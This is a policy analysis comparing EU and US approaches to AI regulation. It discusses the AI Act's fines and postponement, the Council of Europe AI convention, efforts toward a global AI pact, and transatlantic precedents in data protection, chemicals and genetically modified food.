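The EU has the better argument on the duties themselves. A German company selling a CV-ranking tool has to test its data and document its system, just as an American vendor does. The American vendor must also appoint a representative in the EU, which is a small extra cost. If American firms pay most of the total cost of compliance, that is largely because they make most of the sales.

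Nagrath's complaint about fines is harder to dismiss, because the maximum depends on a company's worldwide turnover and can be large compared with its AI business. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was running at about $13 billion a year. Its top fine would be $19.7 billion for a banned practice (7 per cent of turnover) and about $8.5 billion for breaking the high-risk rules (3 per cent).

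The same formula affects small companies. Suppose the American vendor and a German rival each have a turnover of €2 million in the EU, but the American vendor also has €18 million elsewhere and the German rival has none. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be €600,000 for the American vendor and €60,000 for the German rival. A German company with large sales abroad would face the higher maximum too, because the formula depends on worldwide turnover rather than nationality. Authorities must also keep fines proportionate. But companies from a large foreign market will more often have large sales outside the EU, and Nagrath is right that this increases their exposure to fines.

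### Whether American pressure caused the delay

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, after ten months of complaints from the Trump administration. European standards bodies had also missed two deadlines in that period, so either the complaints or the missed deadlines could have prompted the proposal.

| Date | Inside the EU | From Washington |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commission drops a planned law on liability for harm from AI | Vance criticises European regulation |
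| April 2025 | Standards bodies miss their first deadline | US mission objects to the draft Code |
| June 2025 | Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen says a delay is possible if standards aren't ready | |
| July 2025 | European executives ask for a two-year pause; Commission refuses | Trade deal reached |
| August 2025 | Standards bodies miss their second deadline | Joint trade statement omits the AI Act |
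| September 2025 | Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi calls for a pause in the high-risk rules | Trump threatens a trade investigation over a Google fine |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the delay on the 19th | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links steel tariffs to digital rules on the 24th |
| July 2026 | Delay becomes law | Trump promises a trade investigation over technology fines |

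Some evidence suggests that pressure from Washington influenced the Commission's proposal. Shortly before the Commission published it, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. A government that fears tariffs may also avoid new disputes without being asked. Officials would have reason to deny American influence, because admitting it would invite more threats. When the Commission dropped the liability law, Virkkunen attributed the decision to competitiveness, not American pressure.

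Others blame companies more than governments. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* summarises an analysis by Amnesty International that stresses lobbying by large technology firms, including Amazon, which has an annual lobbying budget of €7 million. Many of these firms are American, so corporate pressure is hard to separate from government pressure. But European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also asked for a pause in July 2025.

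The EU's choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing of its decision, and it suggests that the EU was probably not trying mainly to please Washington. The rules for general-purpose models fall most heavily on American developers, and the US mission had objected to them, but the EU kept them on schedule and began enforcing them in August 2026. It postponed the rules for hiring, credit and regulated products, which also affect thousands of European companies and depended on the missing standards.

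The European Parliament also supported the delay, adopting its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its stated reason was to allow time for guidance and standards. The majority included many members who did not want to help Trump and who added a new ban to the Act in the same vote.

The late standards alone are enough to explain the postponement. American pressure more plausibly strengthened the wider campaign to cut European regulation, but that campaign had started before Trump returned to office. Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which criticised the burden of EU technology rules, came out in September 2024. Records of the talks between the Commission and the Trump administration could change this assessment, especially if they showed that American officials had specifically asked for a delay to the high-risk rules.

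If the EU hoped to win goodwill by postponing the rules, it got little. The law postponing them appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, the same day Trump promised his investigation.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States and the EU have both signed one treaty that deals with AI and discrimination, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The Biden administration, the Commission (on behalf of the EU) and the United Kingdom signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

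Countries that join must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, protect equality and privacy, and give people enough information to challenge decisions that rely substantially on AI. National security and most research are exempt. A conference of the member countries reviews progress, but no court can fine a country that falls short.

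These obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the same risks. The United States and some other countries wanted this flexibility during the negotiations, while campaigners wanted the same obligations for everyone.

The convention's effect on the CV-ranking tool would depend on this choice. The EU plans to implement it through the AI Act, which already covers private employers. The United States could tell the other members that Title VII and voluntary guidance were its appropriate measures, in which case the Colorado employer would have no new duties. The convention could have more effect on federal hiring, because agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.

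The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. It takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have ratified it, and the administration is unlikely to do so because it opposes international AI regulation.

### The push for a global pact

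The EU is now seeking a broader agreement, mainly on the most powerful models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a similar organisation, a Technology Stability Board for AI. Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposed international regulation but promised to keep trying.

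The Democrats' victory in the November midterms gave European officials some hope. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She points to incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face as problems that no country can handle alone.

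Congress has limited power to secure an international agreement. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote, so Democrats would need Republican support even for a treaty that Trump had signed. Trump, who has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", has given little sign of wanting one. Even a looser arrangement between national safety institutes, which would not require a vote, would need his administration's cooperation.

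Investment is also a priority for European leaders, who discussed it at length when they met in Dublin on 13 November for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Von der Leyen expected to mobilise about €30 billion for seven very large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). European Council President António Costa stressed international cooperation on AI and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.

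A pact on these lines would probably leave hiring alone, because the incidents behind it were hacks and loss of control.

### Where state lawmakers and Europeans could agree

American states may be easier partners for the EU than the federal government is. In December 2025 the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, took three state legislators (a Republican from Utah and Democrats from Virginia and Massachusetts) to Paris and Brussels to meet European lawmakers and officials. The Fund concluded that agreement was most likely in the near term on children's safety and "redlines", meaning uses of AI that governments consider unacceptable.

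Existing laws partly support this conclusion. The EU bans social scoring, and Texas's AI law bans it for government agencies. The EU's new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent resembles Minnesota's ban on "nudification". In 2025, Congress made publishing such images a federal crime and required platforms to remove them on request. Trump signed that law, which suggests that even an administration hostile to AI regulation will accept some limits when the harm is obvious and involves sexual abuse.

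The German Marshall Fund recommends a regular dialogue between state and European legislators, along with a public database of audit results and other evidence. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so the dialogue could produce similar laws but not a binding agreement. Similar laws could still be useful. If Connecticut and Germany collected comparable figures on hiring tools, for example, researchers could compare how notices and bias checks worked in practice.

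Three legislators on a study tour are a small sample, and people who join such tours are probably more open to European ideas than their colleagues. One of them, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, had sponsored the bill on high-risk AI that Governor Youngkin vetoed. Even so, the German Marshall Fund did not include hiring in the two areas where it thought agreement was closest.

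## Why the two systems differ, and what earlier transatlantic disputes show

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after Donald Trump's first term ended and two months before the EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council. Relations were improving, but the two sides were already taking different approaches to AI. This was mostly because they make law and settle disputes differently, and those differences are decades older than the current trade quarrel.

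### One market and a ready-made template

The EU's treaties let it replace differing national rules that obstruct trade between member states, and the AI Act is based mainly on this power. If Germany and Spain had each written a law on hiring software, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool would have had to comply with both.

A new EU law against discrimination is harder to pass than a market law because it generally needs the agreement of every national government. A broad equality law that the Commission proposed in 2008 had still not passed in 2021. A market law, such as the AI Act, needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Parliament passed the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The difference in voting rules helps to explain why the EU uses product law, including the CE mark, to regulate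 software that ranks people.

The EU also had a model to copy. Since 1985 it has regulated many products by putting broad safety requirements in law and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the AI Act follows this product-safety template, though people often describe the Act as a law about rights.

The single market explains why the EU wrote one law, but not why that law is so demanding, since a lighter one would also have unified the market. The template explains more of the law's content, and its heavy reliance on standards that are mostly unfinished.

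### Why the United States relies on courts and older laws

Congress has a similar power over trade between the states, so it could pass an American AI Act. Such a law would usually need the support of 60 senators, the House and the president, and no proposal for high-risk uses has come close to getting it.

American law also makes it easier to sue. Lawyers can represent thousands of people in one case, work for a share of the winnings, and demand the other side's internal records before trial. In much of Europe, a plaintiff who loses must pay part of the winner's legal costs. At least in theory, a country where people can easily sue has less need to check products before they are sold. The Workday case shows the strength and weakness of relying on lawsuits, since thousands of people have joined it but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

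The EU is making some lawsuits easier. Its revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the directive could help a patient harmed by faulty software but not a rejected job applicant.

The two systems also differ in how they protect free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, and the Supreme Court has applied it to the use of data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. European courts also protect expression, but they weigh it against rights such as privacy. This difference matters most for chatbots, deepfakes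 and online platforms. American officials have warned that the EU's Digital Services Act could infringe Americans' speech rights, according to King & Spalding's *Transatlantic AI Governance* (2025). Free speech explains much less about hiring, where no court appears to have struck down an AI law on First Amendment grounds.

American agencies also have less freedom to stretch old laws than before. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a company disputed the FDA's view that sepsis-prediction software is a medical device, the court would now decide for itself what the statute means. The decision also limits agencies that want to regulate less, since judges need not accept a narrow new reading of discrimination law from the EEOC. But the ruling came three years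 after the EU proposed the AI Act, so it cannot explain why the two systems first diverged. Congress can still give an agency explicit powers over AI.

### Industry and public opinion

The United States has far more to gain than the EU from a thriving AI industry. American organisations produced about 40 large foundation models (general models that others build on) in 2025, compared with about three from the EU, according to Chhangani and Kumar. Three American companies provide the cloud computing for roughly 70 per cent of European digital services. A government finds it easier to regulate an industry when most of the costs fall on foreign companies.

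The EU's record only partly fits this explanation. In 2026 the EU postponed rules that affect its own banks and employers while enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. But the Commission's original proposal left out general-purpose models and covered hiring and credit, where thousands of European companies would have to comply.

Public opinion explains less of the difference than one might expect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026) summarises a survey in which the political scientist Andreas Jungherr and his institute asked 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in policing and the military. Germans and Americans gave similar answers, and both rated most uses above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. People's general view of AI predicted their support better than their nationality did.

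The survey casts doubt on the idea that the EU has stricter rules because its citizens fear AI more, although it did not cover hiring and Germans do not represent all Europeans. Jungherr puts more weight on elites, arguing that American enthusiasm comes largely from industry, while officials in Brussels and Berlin are more comfortable with rules that protect established companies.

### What an election could change

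| Factor | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|
| EU power to unify market rules | A treaty change that all 27 members ratify |
| US division of power between Congress, the president and the states | A constitutional amendment |
| US court rulings on speech and agency powers | New Supreme Court decisions, usually over many years |
| Where AI developers are based | Years of investment |
| The 60-vote rule in the Senate | A majority of senators willing to drop it |
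| US federal enforcement priorities | A new president, next due in January 2029 |
| The AI Act's dates and duties | A majority of EU governments and of Parliament, which next faces election in 2029 |

American enforcement may now change even more with each president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. A president who disagrees with commissioners can therefore replace them before their terms end.

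### Whether Europe is more cautious

A common explanation for the AI Act is that Europeans generally take more precautions against new risks. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tested that claim in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled a list of 2,878 distinct environmental, health and safety risks from studies and other published sources, then drew 100 at random.

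Two researchers then judged which side had the stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. The scores therefore reflect how early each side acted as well as how strictly. If Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States matched it in 1990, each year from 1980 to 1989 would score +1. The researchers also calculated a second set of scores that gave more weight to judgements they were confident about.

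The average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Both are close enough to zero that chance could explain the difference. The pattern varied widely between risks.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
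| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks on which the researchers found no rules at all. European rules became slightly stricter relative to American ones after about 1990. The change over the whole period was equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

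David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, sees a much larger change. In his book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which he summarises in The Regulatory Review, he argues that American rules were generally stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that European rules have generally been stricter since. His American examples include rules on car emissions and drug approvals, and his European examples include rules on chemicals, beef hormones, genetically modified food and climate change.

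Vogel gives three causes. The European public demanded more protection after 1990, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. American politicians split along party lines over regulation, but European conservatives often continued to support it. American agencies increasingly needed strong evidence of harm before they could act, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product when its risks are still uncertain.

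The two accounts differ mainly because Vogel chose prominent cases and Hammitt and his colleagues drew theirs at random. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that only 5 of their 100 risks followed the full reversal Vogel describes. Vogel replied that he was studying important risks that businesses cause, and that counting every risk equally could miss a shift in the important ones. Wiener and colleagues found that the share was still only about 6 per cent among the roughly 80 risks in their sample that businesses cause. They added that the United States has regulated tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, two of the deadliest risks in either book, more strictly than Europe since 1990.

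They also question Vogel's third cause. American presidents were requiring economic analysis of new rules well before 1990, and the EU started doing similar assessments in 2001, so the timing does not fit a divergence that began in 1990.

The random sample is better evidence about regulation as a whole, and it rules out the simple explanation that Europeans are more cautious than Americans. But it is weaker evidence about AI, because the data end in 2004, measure rules as written rather than as enforced, and weight minor and major hazards equally. Vogel's cases are more like AI because they involve prominent products traded across the Atlantic. Wiener and colleagues agree with him that the EU has been stricter on chemicals and genetically modified food.

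AI regulation is also uneven, as one would expect from the random sample. For example, the United States was stricter in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market.

### Data protection: a gap of three decades

Since 1995 EU law has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so the gap between EU and US law has lasted 31 years. State privacy laws, beginning with California's in 2018, have narrowed it somewhat for residents of those states.

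Officials have bridged the gap with three successive agreements. Under each, American companies publicly promise to follow European-style principles, and the FTC enforces those promises. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first agreement, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020, because American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk, as Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* explains. With no agreement in place for the next three years, many companies relied on standard contract terms that the Commission had approved. The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, followed in 2023.

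More than 3,700 organisations used the framework in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, has appealed to the Court of Justice after a lower EU court dismissed his challenge to it in September 2025. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases ended the first two agreements, is preparing another challenge.

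Schrems relies on *Trump v. Slaughter*. EU law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and the Commission's decision approving the framework mentions the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement from his organisation, noyb. Duball reports that at a privacy conference in November, the American official in charge of the framework said the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and a Commission official was also confident the framework would survive the ruling. The FTC does keep that power, but this does not answer the objection that a president can now dismiss commissioners for using it.

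Of the three precedents, data protection is the closest in subject to AI regulation, because it involves software, fundamental rights and many of the same companies. The dispute also affects the CV-ranking tool. If the German employer sends applications to the vendor's American servers, it may depend on the framework to do so lawfully.

Data agreements would be hard to copy for the AI Act, though. They work because the EU accepts American commitments as adequate protection. The AI Act has no such option for hiring tools, so an American vendor that sells them in Germany must meet the Act's requirements itself. The Act does allow agreements under which foreign bodies can assess products for the EU market. This could help makers of medical devices, but hiring tools don't need an outside assessment, so there is no certificate to recognise.

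### Chemicals: a gap that Congress narrowed

Under a 1976 law, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical already on the market only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk. This standard was so hard to meet that in 1991 a court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. In 2006 the EU adopted a law called REACH, which makes companies register safety data on most chemicals they produce or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year.

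Vogel's *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*, written for the Scholars Strategy Network around 2012, used chemicals as an example of American inaction. In 2016 Congress changed the law on chemicals, and the House approved the final text by 403 votes to 12. The EPA must now review existing chemicals in order of priority and decide whether a new one is safe enough before it goes on sale. In 2024 the agency used these powers to ban the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

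The gap was therefore at its widest for about a decade. It then narrowed but did not close, because the EPA still has to establish the risk of an existing chemical, while the EU makes companies supply data first. Chemical companies supported the reform partly because states had begun to pass their own restrictions, and the new law limited the states' power to restrict chemicals that the EPA had reviewed.

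Since 1981, an agreement among OECD members has helped bridge the US and EU systems for regulating chemicals. Members accept each other's safety tests if the laboratory follows agreed methods, so a company can test a chemical once and submit the results on both sides of the Atlantic, even though regulators may reach different decisions.

The politics of chemicals resemble those of AI. In both cases, the EU demands evidence before sale, American regulators mostly have to find problems themselves, and state laws have given companies a reason to want a federal law. But chemical makers accepted new federal duties in return for uniform rules, and vendors of AI hiring tools have not yet shown that they would do the same.

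Shared tests would also be harder to arrange for AI than for chemicals. A chemical affects a laboratory animal the same way in Ohio and Bavaria, but a hiring tool's bias can vary from one employer to the next. The United States and the European Union could still agree on how to run a bias test, even if every employer had to run it on its own applicants.

### Genetically modified food: a gap that outlasted a trade case

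The United States decided in 1986 to regulate genetically modified crops under existing laws, much as it now regulates AI. The EU adopted special approval rules for them in 1990, then stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this halt as a political decision to wait for stricter rules.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. A WTO panel found that the EU had applied an unofficial moratorium on approving biotech products from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). By the time the panel ruled, the EU had resumed approvals, though under tougher rules on labelling and tracing. Canada and Argentina settled their complaints by agreeing to regular talks (Congressional Research Service, *Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2010). USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing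 of Biotech Products* still lists the American complaint as pending.

Winning the case did little for American farmers. Around 2012, 5 per cent of processed food in Europe contained genetically modified ingredients, compared with 70 per cent in the United States, according to Vogel.

The EU made its largest concession in June 2026, when it adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. It will treat plants like ordinary crops if they have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) describes a shift towards judging a plant by its genes instead of how it was made. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that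 the reform leaves out farm animals and microorganisms. The new rules start two years after the law enters into force.

This partial reform came 27 years after the moratorium began, and the pressure for it came mostly from inside the EU. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) emphasises European farmers' competitiveness and their dependence on imports. The Digital Omnibus on AI came from a similar wish to make European companies more competitive. Both cases suggest that the EU relaxes its rules more readily when its own producers want a technology than when a trading partner makes threats.

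The United States also changed its rules. In 2016 Congress required labels on many genetically modified foods, mainly because Vermont had introduced its own labelling rule, which the federal law displaced. As with chemicals, state action led companies to accept a federal requirement in exchange for uniform rules. But Congress has not responded to state privacy laws in the same way.

EU rules on AI, like those on genetically modified food, depend on the method used as well as the result. The AI Act, for example, covers ranking by software but not by managers. But European shoppers could avoid modified food and lose little, whereas European companies already use AI and would lose from being cut off from it. The United States and the EU are therefore less likely to differ as widely over AI as over crops.

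### What Engler and the Atlantic Council expected

Alex Engler's *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (Brookings, April 2023) traced the divergence mainly to legal authority. Engler found that the two governments endorsed almost the same principles, such as accuracy, safety and non-discrimination. But the AI Act would give European regulators the power to enforce all of them, while American agencies had to adapt older laws that covered only some.

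Engler's main forecast, that the United States and the European Union would be significantly misaligned on hiring, education and credit, has held at the federal level. He was also right that writing standards for so many uses would be very difficult, that online platforms would become a source of conflict, and that state AI laws could lead to a fight over pre-emption.

Two of his other expectations look weaker. He thought EU authorities would catch up with American agencies because they would have a stronger mandate and more money, but several member states were slow even to name their authorities. He also thought the United States would very likely adopt EU standards for AI in physical products eventually. Nobody can judge that until the rules for those products start in 2028, and the EU has already moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements.

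Forecasts based on one administration's behaviour have proved the least accurate. In February 2022, Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* cited the Biden administration's new rules and appointments as signs of convergence. Trump reversed much of that policy within days of returning to office.

Chhangani and Kumar, writing for the Atlantic Council in September 2025, attributed the divergence to differences in regulatory philosophy, economic structure and geopolitics. They described American policy as "reactive and temperamental" and EU policy as the product of years of discussion. They also saw a tension between the EU's wish for independence and its reliance on American models, cloud services and chips, and expected that tension to continue for several years.

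The first half of that contrast has held up well, as the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed. The second half has not, because the Commission proposed to delay and amend its own rules less than two months later. Chhangani and Kumar also thought both American parties were reluctant to regulate AI heavily. Congress is still broadly reluctant to do so for high-risk uses, but members of both parties have since sponsored bills that would impose binding duties on frontier developers.

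They concluded that closing the gap looked harder than it had a year earlier. They were right about federal rules on hiring and lending, but the gap between the EU and US states on rules for the most powerful models began to narrow the day their article appeared, when California's governor signed SB 53.
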